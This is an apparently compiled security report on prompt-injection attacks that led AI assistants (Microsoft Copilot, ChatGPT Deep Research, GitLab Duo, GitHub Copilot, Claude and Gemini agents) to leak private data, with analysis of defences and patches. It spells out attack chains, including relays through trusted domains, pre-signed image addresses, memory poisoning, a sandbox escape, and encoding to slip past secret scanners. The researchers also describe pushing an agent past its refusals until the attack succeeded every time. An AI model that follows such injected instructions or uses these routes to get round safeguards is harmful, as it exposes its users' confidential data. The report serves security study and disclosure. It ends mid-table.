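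Microsoft told Goldman that Aim had reported the issue so that it could be addressed "before our customers were impacted". Aim also knew of no affected customers, and an entry made by the US cybersecurity agency CISA three days after disclosure lists exploitation as "none". These statements are probably not independent, since only Microsoft could examine the service's records. It controlled both Copilot and the Teams relay and could have searched for requests like Aim's, but it did not publish how it checked. The claim that no customers were affected is still plausible, because the chain took a specialist team months to find and Aim kept it secret until Microsoft had closed it.

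### Which measures would have broken the chain

Reddy and Gujral assess eight possible defences against the steps of EchoLeak. Their assessment is theoretical and based on public information. They ran no experiments, although one passage refers to "our tests".

| Measure | How it works | Steps it should block | Should it stop the zero-click leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt partitioning | Tags outside text so that the model can treat it differently | Scope violation, classifier bypass | No |
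| Provenance gating | Uses only internal sources by default | Scope violation, link-filter bypass | No |
| Output policy gate | Permits only approved formats in answers | Scope violation, classifier bypass, link-filter bypass | No |
| Address allow-list or deny-list | Restricts the addresses an answer may contain | Link-filter bypass, relay | Yes |
| Strict content security policy | Restricts the servers the browser may contact | Automatic image loading, relay | Yes |
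| Signed media proxy | Loads images only through a server that checks a signature | Automatic image loading, relay | Yes |
| Human approval | Asks a person before using external content | Scope violation, classifier bypass, link-filter bypass, automatic image loading | Yes |
| Egress monitoring | Looks for private data in outgoing traffic | None | No |

Some of these ratings are hard to reconcile with the rest of the case study. Reddy and Gujral rate provenance gating as unable to stop the zero-click leak, yet elsewhere they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The second judgment is more convincing, because an email that stays out of the prompt cannot instruct the model, and the later steps never begin. The protection would not apply if the employee explicitly asked Copilot to include outside mail.

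The pessimistic rating fits prompt partitioning better. Reddy and Gujral call for a hard separation between trusted and untrusted text, but they outline a method of putting tags around outside content and telling the model not to obey anything inside them. This resembles Spotlighting, which Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft introduced in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Microsoft classes Spotlighting as probabilistic because the model still has to interpret the tags correctly.

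A strict content security policy would have worked only if no server on its list of allowed domains could relay the request. Reddy and Gujral recommend allowing only the application's own essential domains, without entries that cover every subdomain. But Teams was one of Microsoft's own domains. A shorter list would have left fewer possible relays, but someone would still have had to check what each remaining server could fetch.

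The same problem affects Microsoft's distinction between probabilistic and deterministic defences. A deterministic defence follows a fixed rule and is supposed to guarantee that a particular attack fails. Copilot's link filter and content security policy were both deterministic, but the filter covered only one way of writing a link, and the policy did not account for relays. Fixed rules are still better than a model's judgment for stopping data theft, but they guarantee protection only against the routes their designers considered.

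Microsoft has since built a setting close to provenance gating. *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) says the setting prevents Copilot from citing, summarising or otherwise using email from outside domains. It is off by default. A public preview began in June 2026, and in November Microsoft postponed the start of general release from January 2027 to June 2027.

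*DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Copilot, once blocked from processing external email, could no longer find a message from Google about payments that was still in the inbox. The block applies to mail that arrived before an administrator turned it on, so the same question can produce a different answer afterwards. It also covers mail from sister organisations that a company has formally linked to its own. Because so much useful information arrives from outside, the review suggests that companies could apply the block only to likely targets such as executives.

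The setting identifies outside mail by the sender's domain, so a stranger's message would presumably count as internal once an employee forwarded it to a colleague, even though it still contained the payload.

In July 2026, Microsoft also added prompt injection detection for incoming email to its Defender service. Defender quarantines messages that it identifies with high confidence before an assistant can process them. The feature is on by default for customers on certain plans, but the announcement gives no detection rate (Microsoft, 2026). An email like EchoLeak's, worded as advice to a colleague, would be among the hardest to identify with high confidence.

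## ShadowLeak and ReLeak: later thefts of mailbox data

EchoLeak relied on the victim's browser to load an image from Copilot's answer. Some assistants could already contact outside servers directly. In September 2025, the security company Radware published ShadowLeak, an attack in which ChatGPT read a planted email and then opened a web address containing data from the victim's mailbox. By December 2026, another team had extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through files that Copilot wrote and code that it ran. Researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations.

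### A research agent with access to Gmail

OpenAI launched Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT, in February 2025. Given a topic, the agent spends five to thirty minutes reading websites and documents, then writes a report with sources. Users can also connect it to private accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research when it had access to both a Gmail account and the web.

Opening a web page can leak data, because the page's address can contain text from an email, just as an image address can. An agent that reads private mail and opens web pages can therefore leak that mail even if it never displays anything.

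In Radware's example, one email in the inbox resembled a message from a personnel department and contained an employee's full name and home address. Another, from the attacker, looked like a follow-up about a restructuring. It contained instructions to look up those details and submit them to a server described as a public employee directory but controlled by the attacker. The user then asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails and check every source about a new employee process. The agent read both emails and opened the attacker's URL with the employee's details in it. It did not ask the user to confirm, and the interface showed no sign of the request.

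The user made the attack easier by telling the agent to read a whole day's mail. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email entered the prompt only if the system selected it over the company's other documents. Radware gives no results for narrower questions, which might not have led the agent to the attacker's email.

### From refusal to a 100% success rate

The researchers' first attempts failed. When they emailed a plain request for the agent to send personal data to an outside address, the agent recognised it as malicious. When they claimed that the user had asked for the transfer, the agent treated the address as suspicious and searched for it on the web instead of opening it.

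The researchers then asked the agent which tools it had, studied the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, and learned that one tool could request a web page directly. When an email named this tool, the agent sometimes tried it, but the request often failed, probably because of further restrictions on suspicious addresses. They added text to the email that blamed the failures on a poor connection and told the agent to keep trying. This worked more often, but the agent sometimes opened the address without including the data.

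The last obstacle was that the agent would not put readable personal details into the address, so the researchers told it to encode them first and said this would keep them secure. According to Radware, the model encoded the details before passing the request to the software that carries out tool calls, so that software received only a harmless-looking string. Radware inferred this from the agent's behaviour, but it fits the order in which the attempts failed and succeeded.

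With this change, the attack succeeded in 100% of repeated tests. Radware does not say how many tests it ran, and it had refined the email against this one agent. The result shows that OpenAI's safeguards could fail consistently against a well-prepared email, but not how often a less persistent attacker would have succeeded or how the same email would have worked with other users' questions.

The final email also addressed the assistant openly, whereas EchoLeak's avoided any mention of an assistant in order to pass Microsoft's injection classifier. The final email repeatedly told the assistant that it had full authorisation and warned that the report would be deficient if it skipped the last step. The obstacles Radware described were the model's own training and the limits on its browsing tool, and this kind of pressure helped with both.

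### Exfiltration from the provider's servers

Companies usually watch for data theft on their own equipment. A web gateway inspects traffic leaving the network, monitoring software runs on employees' computers, and browser policies limit which sites a page may contact. None of these could detect ShadowLeak's request, because it went from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. The company's records would show at most that an employee had used ChatGPT.

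Radware calls this a service-side leak and contrasts it with client-side leaks such as EchoLeak, in which content displayed on the victim's device sends the data. The difference is smaller than the labels suggest, because according to Aim, EchoLeak's final request also came from a provider's server, the Teams relay. Unlike EchoLeak, ShadowLeak did not need the victim's browser, so nothing had to appear on the victim's screen.

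It also let the attacker send the data to any site. OpenAI often restricted the images in ChatGPT's answers to known and trusted domains, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages that the agent could open. Restricting pages is harder than restricting images, since a research agent is useful largely because it can open pages that nobody listed in advance.

Radware suggests two defences for companies. The first is to remove invisible styling and odd characters from emails before the agent reads them. Radware expects this to be much less effective against an agent that attackers have hijacked, and it would also miss instructions written in ordinary visible text. Radware prefers the second defence, which continuously compares the agent's actions with the user's original goal and blocks any departure from it. Radware reports no test of this defence, and was inviting readers to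 join a private trial of its own product for protecting agents. A customer's monitor would also need to observe actions taken inside OpenAI's systems, which Radware says existing company defences cannot do.

Gmail was the only connected account in the demonstration. Radware argues that the same method would work through shared files, calendar invitations, Teams messages and GitHub issues, since Deep Research could read all of these and outsiders can often write them. The argument is sound for the injection itself, but each source could present text to the agent differently, and Radware published no tests of them.

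Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025 through Bugcrowd, a vulnerability-reporting platform, and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged the flaw and marked it as resolved on September 3. The findings became public on September 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*.

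### ZombieAgent, a way around the fix

Radware soon found another way to get data out of ChatGPT, which it called ZombieAgent. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that OpenAI patched the vulnerability on December 16, 2025. Radware (2026) announced ZombieAgent on January 8 and described it as affecting all ChatGPT models, whereas ShadowLeak had targeted Deep Research.

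In ShadowLeak, the agent built a new address out of the stolen data. ZombieAgent's email instead supplied a set of finished addresses, and the agent leaked data one character at a time by opening them, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. A rule that stops an agent from adding private data to an address doesn't prevent this, because the agent opens each address unchanged and reveals the data through which ones it chooses. The method is slow, so it suits a name or a login code better than a long contract.

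OpenAI responded by stopping the agent from opening links that came from emails, except some well-known ones. This rule depends on where an address came from rather than what it contains, so it fits the attack better. It probably inconveniences users, who may sometimes want the agent to follow a link in a message from a small supplier or a school.

ZombieAgent could also outlast a single conversation. ChatGPT has a memory feature that stores information from conversations, and Radware's *ZombieAgent* notes that it is on by default. In the researchers' attack, according to SecurityWeek, the user shared a malicious file with ChatGPT, and instructions in the file changed the rules stored in memory. From then on, ChatGPT read an email from the attacker and followed its instructions every time the user sent a message. It also saved any sensitive information the user mentioned.

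OpenAI had anticipated some of this danger and normally prevented ChatGPT from using its memory in the same chat as connected accounts, which should have kept stored instructions away from the mailbox. The planted rules got around this restriction by making the agent read its memory first, carry out the attacker's instructions and only then answer the user. Starting a new chat would not have ended the attack, because the rules were stored in memory.

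TechRadar lists zero-click, one-click, persistent and spreading forms of ZombieAgent. The persistent form was not zero-click, because the user had to share the malicious file. Radware also warned that the flaw could lead to a worm-like campaign inside organisations, in which each compromised assistant helps to infect others, as in Greshake and colleagues' 2023 demonstration. The warning did not describe an actual outbreak.

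### SearchLeak: instructions in a link

In June 2026, researchers at the data security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot that used a different entry point. The attacker put instructions in a link to Microsoft's own website, and the attack began when the victim clicked it. It could extract emails, calendar entries and security codes, as well as files from the victim's SharePoint and OneDrive storage.

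The link opened Copilot's enterprise search page. Many search pages let a link fill in the search box so that people can share a search. According to Varonis, this page passed the link's text directly to Copilot, so the attacker's words replaced the employee's question. The attacker did not need Copilot to retrieve an email, so a setting that keeps outside emails out of Copilot's prompt would not have prevented the attack.

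The next weakness was a delay in filtering. Copilot displays an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, and a filter was supposed to turn any raw HTML into harmless visible text. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401* explains that the browser briefly treated the HTML as part of the page before the filter acted, which gave the browser enough time to request any image in the HTML.

Copilot's content security policy still blocked the attacker's server, but it allowed images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches it from Bing's own servers. The researchers had the browser give Bing an address on the attacker's server that contained the stolen data, so Bing delivered the data when it requested the picture. EchoLeak had used Teams, another Microsoft service, as a relay in the same way.

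The attack was less dangerous because it required a click, but that click was easy to obtain. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) points out that phishing filters were unlikely to flag a link to a real microsoft.com address. An employee who checked where the link led would also have found nothing wrong with it.

The flaw, CVE-2026-42824, was given conflicting severity ratings. Microsoft labelled it critical, the highest grade on its own scale, but scored it 6.5 out of 10 (medium) on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US National Vulnerability Database gave it a CVSS score of 7.5 (high). TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported a rating of "10/10 critical", which matches neither score. The most likely source of the error is Varonis's phrase "max severity rating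 of critical", which refers to Microsoft's label.

The one-point gap may reflect a disagreement over whether the attack requires the victim to act. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that is easy to exploit over a network without an account, and that exposes confidential data but does no other damage, scores 7.5 if the victim need not do anything and 6.5 if the victim has to act. The National Vulnerability Database had also given 7.5 to EchoLeak, which needed no click. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because other combinations of ratings can produce the same scores. If it is right, Microsoft's 6.5 describes the attack more accurately, since SearchLeak did not work until the victim followed the link.

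### ReLeak: three more routes out of Copilot

On December 3, 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak published three new zero-click attacks on Copilot. Cato Networks had bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the researchers now worked as Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes each attack as a separate chain for taking data out of the assistant.

All three began like EchoLeak, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved when the employee asked an ordinary work question. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions failed each time. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot would not follow direct commands, but that the researchers could mislead it with instructions that looked like legitimate requests.

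The next step differed between chains because each abused a different ability. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) lists the date Microsoft patched each flaw.

| Ability abused | Exfiltration route | Safeguard that failed | CVE | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing images in an answer | The browser loads an image through Bing, which contacts the attacker's server | The browser's list of approved image sources, which let Bing act as a relay | CVE-2026-124115 | November 15 |
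| Writing Office and PDF files | A Microsoft background service opens a link in the saved file | Checks on the chat answer and the browser, which did not cover this service | CVE-2026-124132 | November 11 |
| Running code | The code sends data straight to the attacker's server | The sandbox's block on network traffic | CVE-2026-78501 | September 17 |

#### The image that Bing fetched

In the attack chain that used Bing, Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image in its answer. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing's servers passed the data to the attacker. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that SearchLeak used a similar channel but needed at least one click. Cato's researchers combined the known method of sending data out with an email that Copilot would retrieve by itself.

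Microsoft had dealt with the SearchLeak flaw by mid-June, but Cato reported its findings between July 29 and August 20, so some form of the Bing route was still open or had reopened. SearchLeak needed three weaknesses in a row, one of which was the Bing route. Fixing either of the other two would have stopped that attack but left Bing available as a relay for the next one.

#### The file that a background service opened

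Copilot could by then create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in the employee's OneDrive or SharePoint storage. The researchers' email got it to include a link in a file, with confidential data in the link's address. When Microsoft's servers processed the newly saved file in the background, they followed the link and delivered the data to the attacker.

Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that the requests arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat ended, even though nobody opened the file, so closing the chat would not have prevented the theft. The browser took no part in the transfer, so Copilot's content security policy did not apply.

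The delay would also have made the theft harder to investigate, because a security team would have had to connect an ordinary question to a request that a Microsoft server made several minutes later. However, the saved file could have served as evidence if someone had thought to examine its links.

#### The code that left the sandbox

Language models are unreliable at long calculations, so Copilot can write a short Python program and run it in a code interpreter. These programs need a sandbox because Python can easily contact a server on the internet. Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the interpreter's sandbox. Cato's researchers got around this restriction, and the code sent confidential data directly to an outside server.

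This route needed neither a relay nor a background service. It was also a different kind of failure, because the sandbox did something Microsoft had told customers was impossible, whereas in the other two routes Bing and the file service were doing roughly what Microsoft had built them to do when they fetched an address. Rubrik Zero Labs had described another escape from Copilot's network-isolated sandbox in August 2026, in an attack that started from a malicious document.

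Microsoft rated the flaw critical and raised its CVSS score from 7.4 to 8.6. Antipov reports that the same interpreter is available to custom agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio. Nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those agents.

### Repairs, and the evidence of harm

Microsoft closed the sandbox route four to seven weeks after Cato's report, depending on the report's exact date, and the file and image routes after about twelve to sixteen weeks. The latter may have taken longer because Bing's image search and the processing of saved files have legitimate uses that Microsoft had to preserve, while blocking a sandbox's traffic only enforces an existing rule. As with EchoLeak, customers didn't have to install anything.

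Nobody is known to have used ReLeak in a real attack. When Cato published its findings, it said it knew of no exploitation or affected customers. This is weaker evidence than a search of Microsoft's server records would provide, because Cato would not normally see requests from Bing or the file service. Exploitation was still probably rare or absent because, as with EchoLeak, the attacks took specialist work to find and the details stayed private until the last patch.

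The specialist work is becoming easier to automate. Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Radware's team had refined the ShadowLeak email through a similar cycle by hand. Attackers could also use AI agents this way. Sending thousands of test emails to a real company would risk discovery, but they could test on their own Copilot account instead.

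Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The company sells security products for AI systems, so it has an interest in a gloomy assessment. But the ReLeak findings support its conclusion on one point, because a politely worded email could still direct Copilot more than a year after the same team had demonstrated this. The findings are weaker evidence about Microsoft's defences as a whole, since three successful chains do not show how many other attempts those defences stopped.

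## GitLab Duo and CamoLeak: hidden text in code changes that exposed private code

A maintainer who receives a change from an unknown contributor may ask the assistant built into GitLab or GitHub to explain it. The assistant works with the maintainer's permissions, so it can read both the contributor's text and private code that the contributor can't open. In 2025, Omer Mayraz of the software security company Legit Security used this access to extract private code on both sites. Both attacks were demonstrations, and Legit reports no real use of either. These assistants acted only when a developer asked a question, unlike agents that a workflow starts automatically.

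### Instructions hidden around a merge request

Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published on May 22, 2025, describes the attack on GitLab Duo, an assistant powered by Anthropic's Claude. To answer a question about a page, Duo read the whole page, including the discussion. Duo followed test instructions that the researchers planted in the descriptions and comments of merge requests and issues, in commit messages (the notes developers attach to each saved change), and in source code. An attacker could therefore plant instructions by commenting on someone else's public project, without proposing any code.

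A maintainer might notice a visible instruction, so the researchers also hid some using invisible characters, encoded text, and white lettering made with GitLab's notation for mathematical formulas. In one test, they wrote the payload in characters that don't appear on screen and put it inside a web address in the source code.

### An answer displayed before it was complete

The exfiltration route came from how GitLab displayed Duo's answers. Duo wrote in Markdown, which the chat window converted to HTML line by line as it arrived. HTML in an answer can be a code sample, which the page should show as text, or part of the page, which the browser acts on. Telling them apart depends on the surrounding Markdown, some of which may not have arrived yet. The researchers suspected a problem when they saw a word change style while an answer was still appearing.

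GitLab passed the answers through DOMPurify, a widely used program that removes dangerous HTML. DOMPurify mainly prevents attackers from running scripts in a page, and by default leaves images, links and forms in place. An image was enough to leak data, as in EchoLeak. SearchLeak exploited a similar delay in Microsoft's Copilot a year later.

For the full attack, the researchers hid instructions in the source code of a merge request on a public project. The instructions were for Duo to read the code changes in a private project's merge request, encode them and put them in the address of an image. A victim with access to the private project then asked Duo an ordinary question about a file in the public one. Duo fetched the private changes, and the victim's browser sent them to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image.

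The victim did not have to click a link. Unlike EchoLeak, however, the attack required the victim to ask the assistant about the page that contained the payload. This requirement is easy to meet because maintainers read strangers' merge requests as part of their job.

The payload also named the private merge request that Duo should open. GitLab's addresses follow a simple pattern of project name and number, so a former contractor who remembered the name could probably guess the rest, though a stranger would have had more difficulty.

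Legit argues that the same technique could extract confidential issues, including reports of security flaws that a project has not yet fixed.

### An earlier warning and a partial repair

GitLab had already received a report of a similar leak. *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, March 15, 2024) showed that a comment on a public issue could make Duo offer a link containing the text of a private issue from another project. This attack was less practical because the victim had to click the link, the injections worked about one time in three, and the version that reached another project took two questions. joaxcar expected the injection to be hard to prevent but thought the link was easy to deal with, because GitLab could show no links, show only links to approved domains, or warn users before they left the site.

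GitLab adopted the second option almost thirteen months later. Legit reported its attack on February 12, 2025, and GitLab released a new version of its chat component on April 7. The new version trusts only links to GitLab's domains or the customer's own GitLab server. According to Legit, the new version also stops Duo from displaying images and forms that point elsewhere. One of the test prompts in GitLab's fix is nearly identical to joaxcar's payload, so the developers evidently knew about the older report.

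Accounts differ on whether GitLab also dealt with the injection. According to Legit, GitLab acknowledged the injection as a security issue and confirmed that it had remedied both problems. But Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* reports that GitLab fixed only the display. It says GitLab did not consider the injection a security issue because it did not directly lead to unauthorised access or code execution. The one patch Legit identifies concerns only the display. GitLab may have made other changes on its servers, but hidden comments could still steer another Duo feature shortly afterwards.

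On June 1, 2025, rogerace reported in *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* that any earlier comment on a merge request could change how GitLab Duo reviewed it. The attacker's comment looked like a short greeting because the rest of its text was invisible. When a project member asked for a review, Duo looked up a confidential issue mentioned in the discussion and included its title in the review. The project was public, so the attacker could read the title. In rogerace's tests without the injected prompt, Duo did not reveal the title.

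This attack used no image and no outside server, so GitLab's list of trusted domains could not stop it. GitLab (2025) patched the flaw, CVE-2025-6945, on November 12 and scored its severity at 3.5 out of 10. The score is low because the loss of confidentiality was rated as small, the attacker needed an account, and the victim had to take an action.

### CamoLeak and GitHub's image proxy

Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, published on October 8, 2025, describes a flaw that Mayraz found that June in Copilot Chat, the assistant on GitHub's website. Legit rates the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

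GitHub lets people put hidden comments in a pull request description. Mayraz opened a pull request with instructions to Copilot in such a comment. The project's owner received the usual notification, which did not show the hidden text. When a different user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot followed the instructions. It had that user's permissions, so it could read a repository in a private organisation and put the encoded contents into a link. The user only had to click the link for the contents to leak.

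Removing the click was harder than on GitLab because GitHub's content security policy allowed the browser to load images only from GitHub's own domains. Project pages on GitHub do show images from other sites, but the browser gets them through a proxy called Camo. GitHub uses Camo to hide readers' browser details from other people. When someone saves a document that contains an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address, u, with a Camo address that includes a signature:

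s = HMAC(k, u)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a message with a secret key to produce a short signature. Changing one character of the image's address changes the signature, and nobody can calculate the new one without the key. When a browser requests the image, Camo checks the signature and contacts the outside server only if it is valid.

Camo's signature check should have blocked the leak. In the GitLab attack, the assistant composed a new address that contained the stolen text. Copilot could do the same, but it could not sign the address without GitHub's key, so Camo would not have fetched it.

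Mayraz got around this by having GitHub sign the addresses in advance, through a public interface that converts anyone's Markdown and returns it with signed Camo addresses. Mayraz prepared one address for each letter and symbol, all leading to a server Mayraz controlled, and included the set in the payload. Copilot then spelled out the private text as a row of images, and the server could reconstruct it from the order of the requests. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the victim couldn't see the images.

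The signatures remained valid because Copilot conveyed the data through its choice of addresses, without writing it into them. Copilot also added a random number to the end of each Camo address so that a repeated letter would cause a new request instead of loading a stored copy. This did not invalidate the signature, which covers only the address of the outside image. Radware's ZombieAgent attack later leaked data from ChatGPT through a similar choice of addresses.

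In the main demonstration, Mayraz extracted the description of an undisclosed vulnerability from an issue in a private project. In another, Copilot searched the victim's whole codebase for "AWS_KEY", a label for an Amazon cloud credential, and leaked the result. An attacker could ask for a type of secret without knowing which file contained it. As with Duo, the attack worked only if the victim had access to something worth stealing and asked the assistant about the attacker's text.

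CamoLeak also casts doubt on the signed media proxy, which Reddy and Gujral listed after EchoLeak among the measures that should stop a zero-click leak. GitHub had such a proxy, but its signature proved only that GitHub had processed an address, which GitHub did for anyone who asked.

### GitHub's remedy

Mayraz reported the flaw through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, and GitHub told Legit that it was fixed as of August 14. Legit says GitHub fixed it by turning off images in Copilot Chat completely. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, GitHub described the fix in its notice as disallowing the use of Camo to leak sensitive user information. That description is compatible with Legit's but could also fit a narrower change.

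Removing images is a stronger fix than restricting where they come from. GitHub had tried the weaker fix in 2024, after a similar leak in the Copilot Chat extension for the code editor VS Code. Willison explains in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that it blocked images from untrusted domains. That would not have stopped CamoLeak, because Camo was on a trusted domain. GitLab's repair would fail similarly if an attacker could relay requests through one of GitLab's trusted domains.

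Neither remedy prevents hidden text from influencing an answer, so the assistant can still give bad advice.

The OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies CamoLeak as "realized harm". This overstates what happened, because the private repository Legit identifies in its demonstration was its own, and extracting test data for research is different from stealing a company's code.

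### Corrupted code suggestions

Mayraz used the same control to change the help that developers received. One hidden instruction led Duo to include a malicious JavaScript package in its recommended code. Another made it present a dangerous link as safe, and the link could take the developer to a fake login page. Copilot suggested a package that Mayraz had named "Copilotevil" to a user who had only asked about a pull request.

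The theft was complete once the browser had loaded the images, and the developer had no chance to refuse. A corrupted suggestion does nothing until the developer accepts it, but it could eventually do more damage, because a malicious package can run with the developer's access and may end up in software that other people install. The attacker also doesn't need the assistant to read anything private or contact an outside server. Blocking images doesn't stop this attack, because a package name is ordinary text. GitLab's link filter may help with the fake login page but not with the package.

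Under its current bounty rules, GitHub may pay for a prompt injection that exposes data across repositories, but not for one that only influences Copilot's output. GitHub writes in the rules that "Copilot proposes; you decide," and it regards the outcome as the developer's decision if the developer accepts a change that untrusted text influenced.

This is partly justified, because Copilot can suggest bad code without any attacker, so developers need to check its suggestions anyway. But a developer who accepts the package does not know that a stranger chose it, and hiding the instruction removes the best reason to be suspicious. We also don't know how much protection the developer's review provides, because Legit showed that the suggestions appeared but did not test how many developers would accept them.

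GitHub can still fix problems that don't qualify for a reward under the rules. But researchers have less reason to look for corrupted advice if they can't be paid for it, so published reports probably overrepresent data theft.

### RoguePilot, a payload delivered by opening a workspace

A later attack through hidden comments did not require the developer to ask a question. Orca Security, a cloud security company, called the flaw RoguePilot. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February 2026 that Microsoft, GitHub's owner, had patched it. The flaw affected GitHub Codespaces, an online workspace where developers edit and run code. When a developer opened a workspace from an issue, GitHub automatically gave Copilot the issue's description as a prompt. Orca Security put its instructions in an invisible comment in that description.

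Copilot could run commands and create files in the workspace, but a safeguard was supposed to keep it inside the project's folder. The researchers had prepared a pull request containing a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, to a file outside that folder where the workspace's GITHUB_TOKEN was stored. Copilot fetched the pull request and read the token through the link, which the safeguard did not follow. It then created a data file that referred to an outside web address for a description of the file's format. The code editor automatically requested that address, which contained the token. Because the token gave write access to the repository, the attacker could take over the project instead of only reading from it.

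GitHub now filters out some hidden text before it reaches a model. GitHub says it does not pass HTML comments in issues or pull request comments to its Copilot cloud agent, which carries out assigned coding tasks. In its security rules for such agents, GitHub explains that a maintainer could otherwise assign an issue to an agent without knowing that it contains hidden instructions. The filter would have removed the kind of comment used in CamoLeak and RoguePilot, though those attacks targeted other Copilot products. It would not remove malicious instructions written in visible text.

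## Comment and Control: pull-request and issue text that made agents publish their keys

GitLab Duo and Copilot Chat acted only when a developer asked about a stranger's text, but a workflow can start an agent as soon as the stranger posts it. On April 15, 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026), which describes demonstrations in which text in pull requests and issues got three agents to publish the credentials they were running with. Guan found the flaw in Anthropic's agent first. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted with the research, which later covered agents from Google and GitHub.

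The name "Comment and Control" plays on "command and control", the term for the servers that intruders use to send orders to compromised machines and collect stolen data. In these attacks, the attacker used GitHub for both, writing the orders in a title, an issue or a comment and getting the agent to publish the stolen keys on the same site. Because the attacker needed no outside server, a firewall that blocks unknown destinations would not have stopped the attack.

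### Claude Code Security Review: a key reported as a finding

Claude Code Security Review is a GitHub workflow add-on that uses Anthropic's Claude to check pull requests for security flaws. Guan found that it copied the pull request's title straight into the prompt. An attacker could write a title that seemed to end the description of the pull request and then gave Claude instructions.

This did more harm because Claude could do more than write a review. The add-on started Claude without a list of permitted or forbidden tools, so Claude could run shell commands, which are text commands to the operating system. The add-on also passed Claude all of its own environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Workflows commonly use them to supply keys.

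Guan first had Claude run a harmless command that prints the current account's name and return the result as a security finding. The add-on posted this finding as a comment on the pull request. According to Daily AI Bites, Anthropic then asked whether the method could reach more sensitive data. Guan had Claude list the running programs with their environment variables, and the resulting comment contained an Anthropic API key and a GITHUB_TOKEN.

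The API key was probably more valuable than the token because it still works after the job ends. The output also appeared in the run's log, which Guan considers a stealthier place to collect keys because few people read it and the attacker would leave no trace in the discussion.

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 (critical) and blocked the command that Guan had used to list the programs. Guan calls such fixes "whack-a-mole", because Linux also keeps each program's environment variables in a file, which Claude could read with other commands. Guan recommends allowing an agent only the few tools it needs. An agent that reads a change and comments on it would lose little under this rule, because most of that work does not require a shell.

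### Gemini CLI Action: a false "trusted" section

Google's Gemini CLI Action lets Gemini work on a project's issues. Its prompt includes the issue's title, body and comments, so anyone who can comment can add text to the prompt.

The researchers opened an issue with a payload in the title, then added comments with progressively stronger instructions. The real prompt ended with a section for additional content. According to an article on ThreatCluster, the researchers added a fake section after it and presented the fake one as trusted. This overrode Gemini's safety instructions, and the agent posted its full API key in a public comment on the issue.

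The payload in the Gmail demonstration, which posed as an administrator's order, used a similar trick. Guan gives no success rate for any of the three agents, so the demonstrations show that the attacks could work but not how reliably.

### Copilot Agent: three safeguards and a hidden comment

When a project member assigns an issue to GitHub Copilot Agent, it writes the code and opens a pull request. All three products relied on the model's training and the wording of the prompt to resist injected instructions, but GitHub had also added three safeguards outside the model. One removed sensitive environment variables before Copilot ran a shell command. Another scanned Copilot's changes for secrets before they were uploaded. The third, a firewall, limited which sites Copilot could contact.

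Guan's issue contained a short visible request for debugging and a longer payload in a hidden HTML comment. Unlike the other two attacks, this one needed a person to act, because a project member had to assign the issue to Copilot. That member would have seen only the visible request. The payload told Copilot to list the running programs with their environment variables, encode the list and save it in a file with a harmless-looking name.

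The environment filter covered only the shell. Copilot's main program and a helper program that connects it to other tools still had all the variables. A command in the filtered shell could inspect both programs and read the variables the filter had removed.

The secret scanner looked for the fixed characters with which GitHub's tokens begin. Encoding the list changed those characters, so the scanner found nothing.

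The firewall allowed traffic to GitHub because Copilot has to upload its work there, so Copilot committed the file and opened a pull request as usual. The attacker could download the 158 KB file and decode it. It contained four credentials, including the GITHUB_TOKEN, a token for Copilot's service and a personal access token.

The firewall gap is the hardest to close because the agent needs to upload to GitHub to do its job. The environment filter could have been stronger. If the shell had been unable to inspect other programs, there would have been no credentials for this payload to encode.

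The filter that GitHub now applies to HTML comments would keep this particular payload out of the prompt.

### Which settings expose secrets to outsiders

Guan says a repository is affected if it runs an agent on pull requests, issues or comments from untrusted contributors. The exact conditions differ between the three products.

| Agent | What starts it | What an outsider needs | Credentials leaked in the demonstration |
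|---|---|---|---|
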